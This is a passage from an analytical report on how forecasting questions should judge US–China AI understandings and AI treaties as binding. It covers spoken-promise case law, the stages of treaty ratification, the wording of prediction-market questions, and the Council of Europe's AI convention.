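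The classic judgment on spoken promises is *Legal Status of Eastern Greenland*, which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, decided in 1933. In July 1919 Denmark's envoy in Norway told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen. Denmark hoped that Norway, in turn, would not object to Danish sovereignty over all of Greenland. Eight days later Ihlen replied that his government "would not make any difficulties in the settlement of this question", and he made a note of what he had said.

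In 1931 Norway occupied part of eastern Greenland anyway, and Denmark went to court and won by 12 votes to 2. The judges relied mainly on Denmark's long exercise of authority over the island, but they also held that Ihlen's reply had bound Norway, because he was foreign minister and spoke for his government, on a matter within his job, in answer to a request from another state's representative. Even Dionisio Anzilotti, one of the two dissenters, agreed that no rule required such an agreement to be in writing.

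In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that public statements by France's president and ministers, including some made at press conferences, had bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. No other state had to accept the promise for it to be binding. But the Court said that a statement binds a state only if the state intends it to, and that judges should read narrowly any statements that would limit a state's freedom to act.

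A 1986 case between Burkina Faso and Mali is a closer parallel to Shenzhen. Mali's president had told a French news agency in 1975 that his government would accept whatever border an African mediation commission drew, even if the line ran through his own capital. The judges found that this created no obligation, because nothing had stopped the two countries from making a formal agreement on equal terms if they wanted to be bound by the commission's findings.

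### Whether the leaders meant to be bound

The guardrails are the easiest part to judge. Neither leader defined "minimum guardrails", so nobody could tell whether the United States or China had broken a commitment to them. Ihlen's promise was definite enough that Denmark could tell in 1931 that Norway had broken it. Trump also expressed only an opinion that guardrails would be good, and his rejection of strong regulation the same day makes it even harder to read a legal commitment into his words.

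The understanding on military decisions has a stronger case for counting as an agreement. A rule that a human must take part has some content, and a president has at least as much authority to bind his country as Ihlen had. Bessent also said that competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding, which suggests he considered it firm.

But we don't have the exact words, and they matter. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", then of letting no "major military operation" start without a human. The broad version might prohibit a warship from shooting down incoming missiles automatically, which the narrow version would probably allow. In the Greenland case, the court had Ihlen's own note, and Norway did not deny what he had said. Here the only detailed account comes from an official on one side, describing what two other people agreed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump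 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

China's silence is harder to interpret. Summit accounts leave things out, so it doesn't prove that Xi agreed to nothing. But Xi had just called publicly for human control of AI, and a promise from Trump on military AI would have been a diplomatic success worth announcing. Most likely, the two men affirmed a principle, much as Xi and Joe Biden had done for nuclear weapons in 2024, and Bessent described it in stronger terms than China would have used. Such an affirmation can matter politically, but it is not a legal obligation.

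Of these understandings, the September channel most resembles something states have covered by treaty. Berkowitz reported that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". The United States and the Soviet Union set up that link in 1963 through a signed memorandum, with an annex that specified the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the teleprinters each side would supply. The memorandum entered into force on signature, and the UN's treaty collection includes it. A communication channel can therefore be the subject of a treaty, even one titled "memorandum".

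It would be a stretch to call the two September lists together a treaty as well, even though a treaty can consist of several related documents. Each list was one government's report to the public, unsigned by the other, and the American one also covered coal exports and refined petroleum. The wording on AI leaves out nearly everything the 1963 memorandum specified, and would probably also be too vague to meet the State Department's own test.

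US law also requires officials to put any binding oral agreement into writing. If the government believed that Trump had bound the country in Shenzhen, the understanding should appear on the State Department's monthly list to Congress. Until it does, or until one of the governments publishes a signed text, a resolver whose question requires a legally binding agreement should resolve all three meetings as NO.

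### The market on an AI safety channel

Most betting markets don't require a binding agreement. Around the time of the Beijing visit, Polymarket traders could bet on whether Trump or his administration would announce a US–China "AI safety channel" by 22 May. The rules, which Struct reproduces, counted any communication line, dialogue or other formal mechanism between the two countries concerning AI safety, risk, governance or something equivalent. The announcement had to be definitive, which ruled out suggestions, negotiations and "expressions of openness". It counted regardless of when the channel would start operating, or whether it ever did.

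Either the dialogue or the incident channel in the September fact sheet would have met these rules, but the fact sheet came four months too late for the market.

The May summit is much harder to judge. An agreement to begin talks between governments could count as a "dialogue", and the rules required no signature. But they did require an announcement by the American side, so a Chinese statement would not have been enough, and an American official who said only that both countries wanted to talk would have expressed openness. Struct's copy of the market dates from before trading closed and does not show the outcome. Traders disagreed, and the price of a YES share fell from 65 cents to 38 within about three hours. Only seven people had traded, for a total of $72, so neither price is strong evidence.

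These rules are quick to apply, but the market could resolve YES if the two governments announced a telephone line and never installed it. A YES resolution could therefore show that they were talking without showing that they had restrained anything.

### An AI question worded like the tariff market

The Polymarket rules on a US–China tariff agreement are stricter about who must announce the deal. They require an official, final, mutual agreement and exclude informal and unilateral announcements. Suppose a question used the same wording for "a US–China agreement on AI", with a deadline of 31 December 2026.

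The September commitments alone would resolve the question YES, because both governments announced the same ones in official documents and the agreement to hold a dialogue was final, even though the channel still had to be built. Many people who bet on an "AI agreement" would be surprised to win because of a dialogue and a hotline. Resolution rules for tariff agreements can leave the content mostly unspecified because such agreements nearly always change what importers pay, whereas an agreement "on AI" can be about anything, including an exchange of views.

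If the question opened after September, the answer would depend on Shenzhen. Trump's guardrails would not count, because a television interview is informal and he admitted that the leaders had not discussed what "guardrails" meant. The action plan would not count either, because the leaders agreed only to write it, and the Chinese account doesn't connect it to AI.

Bessent's statement is the difficult one, because "unilateral announcement" has two meanings. In trade, it naturally means that a country announces a measure of its own, such as a tariff cut made without asking for anything in return. Bessent's announcement was not unilateral in that sense, since he described something both presidents had accepted. But the phrase can also mean that only one of the two countries makes the announcement, and in that sense his clearly was unilateral. A resolver would have to choose between these meanings,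 with Reuters and other outlets reporting in headlines that Trump and Xi "agreed".

NO is the better answer. An agreement must be mutual so that one government can't create a YES by describing a meeting in its own favour, and the disagreement over "super intelligence" in September shows that this can happen. Bessent also spoke in a television interview, which counts against a YES under the ban on informal announcements. Still, a resolver who went by the headlines could defend a YES, and traders would have good reason to worry about that.

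The writer of such a question could remove most of the doubt by also requiring that both governments have confirmed the same commitment in their own official documents. The September understanding would meet that condition, but the Shenzhen one would not. The writer should also say which date counts. If the action plan appears in 2027 and includes the rule on military decisions, some people will argue that the presidents agreed to the rule in November 2026 and that the new text only records it. Counting from the day the second government publishes its confirmation would avoid that argument, but any question with a 2026 deadline would then resolve NO.

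## Signature, ratification and entry into force

Neither Trump nor Xi had an AI text to sign at the three summits of 2026. If governments do write an AI treaty, resolvers will have to work out which stage it has reached, because treaties become binding in stages and journalists may report that countries have "agreed" or "joined" at any of them. The stages can be days or decades apart, and some treaties never enter into force.

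### From adoption to signature

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the basic rules for each stage. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains how the Secretary-General applies them as depositary of more than 550 treaties.

*Adoption* settles a treaty's wording. At a conference, a two-thirds vote is enough unless the delegates choose another rule. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, was adopted in an unusual way. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026), the negotiating body in Geneva needed consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September. Adoption does not oblige a government to follow the treaty, or even to sign it. India took part in the test ban talks but has never signed the treaty.

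The treaty then opens for *signature*, sometimes only until a fixed date. Most multilateral treaties use what the handbook calls simple signature, which is subject to later ratification. A state that signs this way has not yet agreed to carry out the treaty. But under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it will not become a party.

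On the usual reading, this interim duty does not require a signatory to comply with the treaty yet, only to avoid making it pointless. Suppose an AI treaty capped the size of training runs. A signatory that trained one model above the cap before ratifying might not breach the duty, because the cap could still work afterwards. It would have a much weaker defence if it spent the interval hiding data centres from future inspectors. A government can also end the duty by sending a letter saying that it does not intend to become a party. The United States signed the statute of the International Criminal Court in December 2000 and sent the UN such a letter in May 2002.

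Some treaties bind on signature alone. The handbook calls this definitive signature and describes it as common in bilateral treaties but rare in multilateral ones. The US–Soviet hotline memorandum of 1963 worked this way. A US–China deal on AI could easily do the same. A question that required ratification would then resolve NO even though the treaty was already in force.

### Ratification and accession

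In domestic politics, *ratification* can mean a parliament's vote, but in international law it is the act by which a state tells the other states that it consents to be bound, normally by depositing a signed document with the depositary. News reports often confuse the two. The vote has no international effect without the deposit. The US Senate approved the Genocide Convention in February 1986, but the United States deposited its ratification only in November 1988, after Congress had passed a law to implement it. A forecast question with a deadline at the end of 1986 could have resolved either way, depending on which act the question writer meant by "ratify".

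Treaties may also allow "acceptance" or "approval", which have the same legal effect as ratification. "Accession" has that effect too, but in a single step, for states that never signed. China acceded to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, long after the signing period had closed, so it is a party but was never a signatory. A question on whether the United States and China would both sign that treaty could therefore never resolve YES if read literally, even though the treaty binds both countries.

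### Why a state can ratify without becoming a party

*Entry into force* is the moment a treaty starts to bind. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has consented to be bound is a "contracting State", whether or not the treaty is in force. It becomes a "party" when the treaty enters into force for it.

Negotiators separate ratification from entry into force because a country that ratified a cap on AI training, for example, would not want to be bound by it while its rivals were not. The treaty can therefore delay everyone's obligations until enough states have consented. Each treaty sets its own threshold. The 1967 protocol on refugees needed six states and took effect the day the sixth joined. The Paris Agreement on climate change needed 55 countries that together produced 55% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and took effect 30 days after meeting that threshold. If a treaty has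 no such clause, every state that negotiated it must consent before it takes effect.

The test ban treaty has the hardest threshold of these. It enters into force 180 days after 44 named countries have all ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists nine that are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023. The same article reports that Tonga's ratification brought the number of parties to 179, but legally the treaty has no parties because it is not yet in force. Its central promise not to test, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) reproduces, applies to "each State Party". The promise therefore binds no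 state yet, and a resolver who relied on the news report would wrongly count 179 states as bound by it.

A state that ratifies early still has an interim duty under Article 18, but only while entry into force is not "unduly delayed". After thirty years, a government could reasonably argue that this treaty's entry into force has been.

A state that ratifies a treaty already in force may still have to wait to become a party. The International Criminal Court's statute takes effect for a late joiner on the first day of the month after the 60th day following the deposit of its ratification. If an AI treaty copied that clause and China deposited its ratification on 1 December 2029, China would become a party on 1 February 2030. A question with a deadline of 1 January 2030 would resolve YES if it required China to ratify and NO if it required China to be a party.

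### Provisional application and withdrawal

States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force or before they complete their own procedures. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade never formally entered into force, but its members applied it provisionally, and it governed much of world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Breaking provisional duties can also be expensive. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, under an energy treaty that Russia had signed and applied provisionally but never ratified.

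A state that is applying a treaty provisionally can normally stop just by giving notice that it won't become a party, but a party has to follow the treaty's rules on withdrawal. If the treaty has no such rules, the party may not be able to withdraw, and if it can, the Vienna Convention requires at least twelve months' notice. The treaty stays in force for the remaining parties, even if there are fewer of them than it needed to enter into force.

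Questions about whether a state "will be party" to an agreement can be ambiguous if the state withdraws. The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016, left on 4 November 2020, rejoined on 19 February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. A question about whether it would be party "by 2021" could be answered either way, because it had been a party for four years but was not one on 1 January 2021.

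### How far apart the stages can be

| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet hotline memorandum | 20 June 1963 | 20 June 1963 | None |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 | About two months |
| Paris Agreement | 22 April 2016 | 4 November 2016 | Six and a half months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 | Nearly three years |
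| Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties | 23 May 1969 | 27 January 1980 | Nearly eleven years |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 10 December 1982 | 16 November 1994 | Nearly twelve years |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | Not in force | More than thirty years so far |

Whether a treaty enters into force can depend heavily on which ratifications it requires, as the two nuclear test bans show. The 1963 treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground, needed ratification by only the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. Any one of 44 governments can keep the 1996 treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

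The Paris Agreement entered into force quickly, partly because the two largest emitters joined on the same day, two months before it took effect. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping, President Barack Obama of US and UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon* (2016) describes how Xi and Obama handed over their countries' documents for joining in Hangzhou on 3 September 2016. The United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2016), issued that day, put the total at 26 countries with 39% of emissions. The United States and China accounted for nearly 38 of those percentage points, and the other 24 countries for little more than one.

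The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature, and neither has ratified it in the thirty years since. So a forecaster who knows only that the two countries have signed an agreement can't infer much about when, or whether, it will bind them.

### The American routes

A question that requires the United States to "ratify" an AI agreement may miss cases where the country joins by another route. Even when an agreement goes to the Senate, the two-thirds vote only gives consent, and the president then ratifies, as ASIL's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains. The Senate route can take a very long time. Hathaway (2008) described the Law of the Sea convention as "languishing in the Senate since 1994" because of a small but determined opposition.

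But the country makes most of its international commitments without that vote (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). Executive agreements can rest instead on the president's own powers, an earlier treaty, or approval by ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress.

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two arms control agreements in Moscow that took different routes to approval in the United States. The first restricted defences against ballistic missiles, and the Senate approved it as a treaty by 88 votes to 2. The second froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, and both houses of Congress approved it by joint resolution. Both entered into force on 3 October. Only the first would have counted in a forecast question that required "a treaty ratified with the consent of the Senate".

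The Paris Agreement is a more recent example. China's legislature approved its ratification, while Obama relied on executive authority and did not ask Congress for a vote, according to EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington. Obama signed an instrument of acceptance, not ratification. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted a dispute over whether he could lawfully join without the Senate, but the UN still counted the United States as having joined. A resolver who insisted on the word "ratification" would have had to count China but not the United States.

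Senate approval is weaker evidence that a commitment will last than it may seem, though some question writers may still want to require it for that reason. The Senate approved the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with 88 votes in favour, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. A favourable vote shows broad support at the time, which would make withdrawal politically harder but not impossible.

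Neither route guarantees a rule that American companies must follow. Mulligan explains that many agreements are not "self-executing", meaning US courts can't enforce them until Congress passes a law. The United States could therefore be a party to a treaty limiting AI training without American developers being legally required to comply.

### One question at two stages

The paired Metaculus questions on a US–China treaty show how the stage a question requires can affect the forecast. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only signature, while its counterpart requires both countries to be party to the treaty. In December 2024, the medians were as follows.

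| Year | Signed | Party | Party as a share of signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| 2035 | 58% | 30% | 52% |
| 2040 | 70% | 37% | 53% |

A treaty by 2040 is likely on the "signed" question but unlikely on the "party" question. Moving from the first question to the second seems to cut the probability by nearly half.

But the last column is almost flat, which doesn't look like a forecast of delay. If ratification were merely slow, the column would rise over time, because most treaties signed before 2030 would be in force by 2040. The forecasts also imply that some treaties would remain stuck. The chance of signature before 2035 was 58%, and the chance of being party in 2040 was 37%. If the two medians are consistent, there was at least a 21% chance (58 − 37) that the countries would sign before 2035 and still not both be bound in 2040. That is more than a third of the cases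 in which they sign before 2035. Yet the figures for 2030 imply that most treaties signed by then would already be in force, which would be fast. The forecasters seem to have expected a treaty either to enter into force quickly, like the Paris Agreement, or to stall, like the test ban, with little in between.

Some forecasters may simply have taken their number for signature and roughly halved it in each row. Others may have answered only one question, or may have read "party to" in its everyday sense of taking part, which would make the gap smaller than it should be. A state can also become a party by accession, without signing first, so a careful forecaster could not treat becoming a party as a subset of signing. Signing cannot be undone, but a state can stop being a party, so a forecaster who expected an American withdrawal would have reason to give a lower number on the second question,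 whatever they thought about ratification.

Few people made these forecasts. According to Metaculus, the "signed" question had 19 forecasters in January 2025. The "party" medians for 2030, 2035 and 2040 were identical in October and December 2024, which suggests that few people were updating them. By the second half of 2025, the "signed" question had 26 forecasters and medians of 26%, 40% and 50% for the three years. The "party" question had 22 forecasters, and its medians had slipped to 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035. The gap for 2030 had narrowed from 15 points to 10, mostly because the "signed" median had dropped by 9 points. The exact size of the gap means little when a median can move that far in a few months with only a handful of new forecasters. The direction of the gap is more believable, because it has been the same in every comparison and has a good legal explanation.

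Other titles don't specify a stage. A third Metaculus question asks whether the United States and China will "reach an agreement" to limit frontier AI development before 2029. It stood at 9% with 144 forecasters in June 2026, according to the sidebar of Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026*. In ordinary English, "reach an agreement" can mean that negotiators settle the terms, leaders sign or the text takes effect. The other two forecasts also differ from this one in subject and deadline, so comparing either with the 9% can't show how much the required stage affects the probability.

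### A market on a single ratification

Manifold's *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* uses ratification, a stage between signature and party status. The proposed Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC) would ban large training runs and dismantle large clusters of AI chips, according to Manifund's *Forecasting Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*. Tolga Bilge, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, has worked on the proposal.

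The market requires only one ratification, deposited by 31 December 2030, and the treaty does not have to be in force. The country whose ratification resolves the market YES might therefore be a contracting state rather than a party, bound only by the interim duty. In the extreme case, it would be the only country to have ratified a treaty that needs fifty ratifications to enter into force.

The criteria are unusually precise about law. They define ratification as consent to be bound through "ratification, acceptance, approval, accession or other established means", so an American acceptance like the one in 2016 would count. They also allow the text to change, as long as the treaty still sets up the two bodies in the proposal and bans large training runs outside the remit of one of them. But they leave a gap if the final treaty allows states to bind themselves by signature alone, because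 a country could then consent without having any instrument to deposit. It would meet the definition of ratification but not the deposit requirement, leaving it unclear whether the market should resolve YES or NO.

The market is a reasonable measure of whether any government will formally endorse this approach. A first ratification would be newsworthy and could come years before a treaty took effect.

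### Which stage should count

Adoption is too early a milestone for almost any question about commitments, because a government can vote for a text without taking on any legal obligation. It is useful mainly to people following a negotiation who want to know whether diplomats can agree on a text.

Signature is a more practical threshold because it usually happens in public on a known date and doesn't depend on how quickly dozens of legislatures act. For a forecast with a deadline a year or two away, it may be the only stage a large treaty can realistically reach. That makes it a good choice for funders of diplomacy. Its weakness is that signing takes little commitment, particularly from an American president who expects the Senate to withhold its consent. The United States has signed but never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the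 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

The test ban is also the best evidence that an unratified treaty can matter. CTBTO (2026), the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring system, credits it with helping to create a powerful norm against testing. CTBTO counts fewer than a dozen tests in the three decades since the treaty opened for signature, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before. India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed, carried out all the confirmed tests since then. In 1996, a forecasting question about whether the United States and China would sign would have been more informative about the next thirty years of testing than one about whether the treaty would enter into force.

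That comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, four years before it signed, so its signature may have mostly formalized a decision it had already made. China's last announced test was in July 1996, less than two months before it signed, which fits better with the treaty having had an effect. The restraint also may not last. The Korea Times reported that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing, and that Trump accused Russia and China of having tested, which they deny.

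Ratification by named states is a better test of commitment than signature, since a government has normally completed its domestic procedures by the time it ratifies. It also keeps a question from resolving NO just because another country was slow to ratify. However, the named states may still be free to do what the treaty forbids if it has not yet entered into force.

Entry into force can be one of the loosest criteria when used alone, though it sounds like the strictest. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons entered into force in January 2021, after 50 ratifications, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined it. An AI treaty could likewise take effect without any state that hosts a leading developer. Question writers should therefore ask whether the treaty is in force for the states that matter, meaning whether those states are parties to it.

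For a policymaker who needs to know whether a rival is under an obligation, party status is the right default, with an exception for treaties applied provisionally. The criteria could require that each named state has consented to be bound "by ratification or any other means", and that the treaty either is in force between them or applies provisionally. This would include executive agreements, accessions and agreements that bind on signature, but exclude a treaty that, like the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has been signed but is not in force.

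Question writers should be especially careful when they combine terms from different stages of treaty-making. The Manifold question on an AI treaty in 2026 requires a text to be both signed and "legally binding", with the Montreal Protocol as its model. Governments signed that protocol in September 1987, but it entered into force only in January 1989. If "legally binding" means already binding on its signatories, the same question asked about the Montreal Protocol in 1987 would have resolved NO. Presumably the creator meant a text designed to become binding, and the wording "signed by at least three countries, whether or not it has entered into force" would have made that clear.

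## Whether the Council of Europe's AI convention counts

An AI treaty already counts as "legally binding" if the term means only that the text is designed to bind. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Twenty states and the EU have signed it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. It isn't in force, so its main duties don't bind any of them yet.

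### What parties would have to do

The convention's aim is to keep activities "within the lifecycle" of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from planning and design to retirement. Under most of the duties, each party "shall adopt or maintain" measures toward goals such as transparency, accountability for harm, equal treatment or privacy.

The articles on remedies are more concrete. If a ministry used an AI system to screen benefit claims, the state would have to make sure that somebody documents the system, and that a rejected claimant gets enough information to contest the decision and has an authority to complain to. It would also have to "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a person.

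Article 16 comes closest to what people worried about dangerous AI usually want. Parties must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", a requirement to test systems before their first use.

Nearly all of this is law in form, because the operative verb is "shall", but the obligations often demand little. "Adopt or maintain" allows a state to comply with laws it already has, as the Council of Europe (2024) confirms in the explanatory report it published with the treaty. The report adds that the measures can include guidance and other non-binding texts, and that no provision is intended to create new human rights obligations. It is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is good evidence of how little the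 negotiators thought some parties would need to change.

### The duty to consider a ban

Article 16(4) could easily mislead a resolver who searched the treaty for words like "ban". It requires a party only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or for another suitable response, if it considers certain uses of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

This duty concerns uses of AI, such as live facial recognition by police, and doesn't mention training models. It therefore isn't a limit on development, meaning a rule that forbids, caps or sets conditions on building certain systems. It also requires only an assessment. A government that studied police facial recognition and decided against a ban would have complied. So would one that concluded the use was compatible with human rights in the first place, since each party makes that judgement for itself.

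### Public bodies and private companies

The convention's requirements depend on who is using the AI. A party must apply them in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a company that screens asylum applications for a government.

For all other private activity, the party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and file a declaration explaining how. It can apply the main duties (Chapters II to VI) to companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, a party doesn't necessarily need new legislation for this and may use voluntary measures. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated the treaty.

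Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed three such declarations in late October 2026:

- **Norway** will apply the main duties to private actors.
- **The EU** will do the same for private actors that market or use AI systems in the EU, by implementing its AI Act, the law on AI that it passed in 2024.
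- **Ukraine** will take other appropriate measures.

Norway's choice would extend the treaty far into the private sector, but Norway has not yet ratified it. Ukraine could perhaps meet its obligation with a voluntary code for companies.

The EU's declaration mostly promises to carry out an existing law, though it sounds as strong as Norway's. The European Parliament approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that EU law sets a higher standard of protection than the convention does. Ratification might still make it somewhat harder for the EU to weaken the AI Act later, because the EU has now promised other countries that companies will be under these duties. But a party can amend its declaration at any time and can leave the treaty with three to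 four months' notice.

The other signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, don't have to choose until they ratify. A forecast question about whether the convention "binds AI companies" therefore has different answers for different parties, and no answer yet for the countries with most of the leading developers outside China.

### What falls outside the convention

The convention doesn't cover national defence at all. A party also doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, even if a private company carries them out, although other international law still applies to those activities. The convention does cover ordinary policing and the civilian uses of a system that also has security uses.

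The exclusion of research matters most for frontier models. The convention does not cover research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run of any size could therefore fall outside the treaty, as long as the company had not released the model and its tests could not interfere in these ways.

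The exclusion has limits. According to the explanatory report, systems that have been made available should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development", so a developer planning a release would have some reason to consider the rules earlier. Parties must also exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks that have arisen in research. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a model that only the developer's own staff use, because a lawyer could argue that the company has not made it available to anyone, even though it is in use.

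### Supervision

Governments would supervise the treaty mainly through a Conference of the Parties, where their representatives would discuss problems, make recommendations and help settle disputes. Each party would have to report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. It would also have to "establish or designate" at least one independent domestic body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance.

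The national body is probably the most demanding requirement for a country without an AI regulator, though the word "designate" would allow it to give the job to an existing office. The convention has no international inspectors or fines. Parties must try to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic jurisdiction. People in the Council's member states can already take some complaints about AI to the European Court of Human Rights, but under a different treaty.

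### Signatures, ratifications and the timing rule

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Fifteen signatories are member states of the Council. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so the answer to a question that required signatures from "at least 25 countries" would depend on whether the EU counts as one signatory or as 27 countries.

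Two of the 21 have ratified the convention. The EU did so on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026), and Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October (Council of Europe, *Recent Changes for Treaties*, 2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) for November showed no further step on the convention as of the 26th.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council member states. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is a member state, and the EU, which isn't, have ratified it, so three more signatories must do so, including at least two member states. Andorra, San Marino and Liechtenstein would be enough. The convention could then take effect with the EU as the only party with a large AI industry.

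Under Article 30, the treaty enters into force on the first day of the month following the end of a three-month period after the fifth ratification. If the fifth ratification came on any day in December 2026, the three months would end in March 2027 and the treaty would enter into force on 1 April. A fifth ratification on 1 January 2027 would move the date to 1 May. The wait is therefore between three and four months, depending on the day of the month.

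This rule can settle a forecast question long before its deadline. The treaty can be in force by 31 December only if the fifth ratification arrives by 31 August that year. That did not happen in 2026, so a question asking whether the treaty would enter into force by the end of 2026 has been certain to resolve NO since September. Forecasters who knew only that two signatories had ratified and that three more could do so at any time might have left some probability on YES.

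The same delay applies to each country that ratifies later. China could not sign the convention because it did not take part in the drafting. It can accede only after the treaty is in force, and only if the Council's Committee of Ministers invites it with the unanimous consent of the parties. Even if the convention entered into force on 1 April 2027 and China was invited and acceded that day, China would not become a party until 1 August.

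### Arguments for and against counting it

The argument for counting the convention is close to conclusive on legal form. The convention has final clauses, a depositary, and a clause that makes consent to be bound depend on ratification. The fact that it does not yet bind anyone shouldn't disqualify it as a treaty, because that test would also rule out the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force.

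"Binding" is harder to apply. The Council of Europe's web page *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* calls the convention the "world's first internationally binding legal text" on AI. That fairly describes what the treaty is designed to do, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether its obligations already apply to governments. The EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina have only the interim duty not to defeat its object and purpose.

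Supporters can also point out that the whole treaty is about AI. Opponents can reply that it is really a human rights treaty, and the explanatory report does state that it isn't meant to regulate "artificial intelligence technologies as such". That would be a good reason to exclude it from a question about AI safety or frontier models, but not from one that asks only for a treaty "on AI", since a treaty about AI's effects on people's rights is on AI by any ordinary reading.

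The claim that the convention is open to the world is weaker. The convention is broader than a regional treaty, since eleven states from outside the Council, including Argentina and Japan, took part in the negotiations, and five of them have signed. But China and India would need an invitation to join, which any single party could block.

The objection that the convention isn't in force is decisive for a policymaker who needs to know what rival states must do today. It matters little for a forecast question about signing, and three more ratifications would remove it.

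A treaty can be international and important without China. China joined the Montreal Protocol only in 1991, more than two years after it entered into force. China's absence is more serious here because many readers want to know whether the United States and China will restrain each other, and a treaty that China has not joined is no evidence that they will. A question written for those readers should name both countries, because an "international" agreement need not include both.

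The best reason to exclude the convention from a question about a "substantive" agreement is that it constrains frontier developers only weakly. It exempts most research before release, lets parties choose voluntary measures for companies, and allows existing law to count as compliance. The case for including it is that Article 16 still requires risk management for released systems, and that the EU has promised to apply the convention to companies. But the AI Act would require those companies to comply with EU rules even without the convention. For the EU, at least, the convention looks like the kind of undemanding treaty that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

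The effect might be greater in countries without an AI law. Bosnia and Herzegovina, for example, will have to name an independent overseer and report on its progress if the treaty enters into force. So the convention could be substantive if the test is whether some governments must create new safeguards for their citizens. There is no good case so far that it would pass a test that requires the leading developers to build or release models differently.

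### The verdict under different wordings

The table shows whether the convention would be enough for a YES. The last column assumes the convention enters into force with the United States and China still outside it.

| Wording of the question | On 5 December 2026 | Once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Have at least three countries signed a treaty on AI that is designed to be legally binding? | Yes | Yes |
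| Has any country ratified a treaty on AI? | Yes, since 28 October 2026 | Yes |
| Is a legally binding treaty on AI in force? | No | Yes |
| Has the United States signed a treaty on AI? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the United States party to a treaty on AI? | No | No |
| Have the United States and China both signed a treaty on AI? | No | No |
| Is there a treaty in force that "controls or monitors AI development"? | No | Arguable |
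| Is there a treaty in force that limits the development of frontier models? | No | No |

The second row depends on the word "country". From May to October 2026 the only ratifier was the EU, which isn't a country. A resolver who overlooked this could have declared YES more than five months early.

The row on development uses wording from the Metaculus questions about a US–China treaty. Someone arguing for YES could cite the explanatory report, which lists model building and fine-tuning among the activities in an AI system's lifecycle, and Article 16, which requires monitoring for risks throughout that lifecycle. Someone arguing for NO could reply that the convention excludes research before release. NO is the better reading, because "AI development" most naturally refers to the work that the exclusion covers, but the words "or monitors" make the decision closer than the question writer probably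 intended. This hasn't mattered so far, because those questions also require China's participation.
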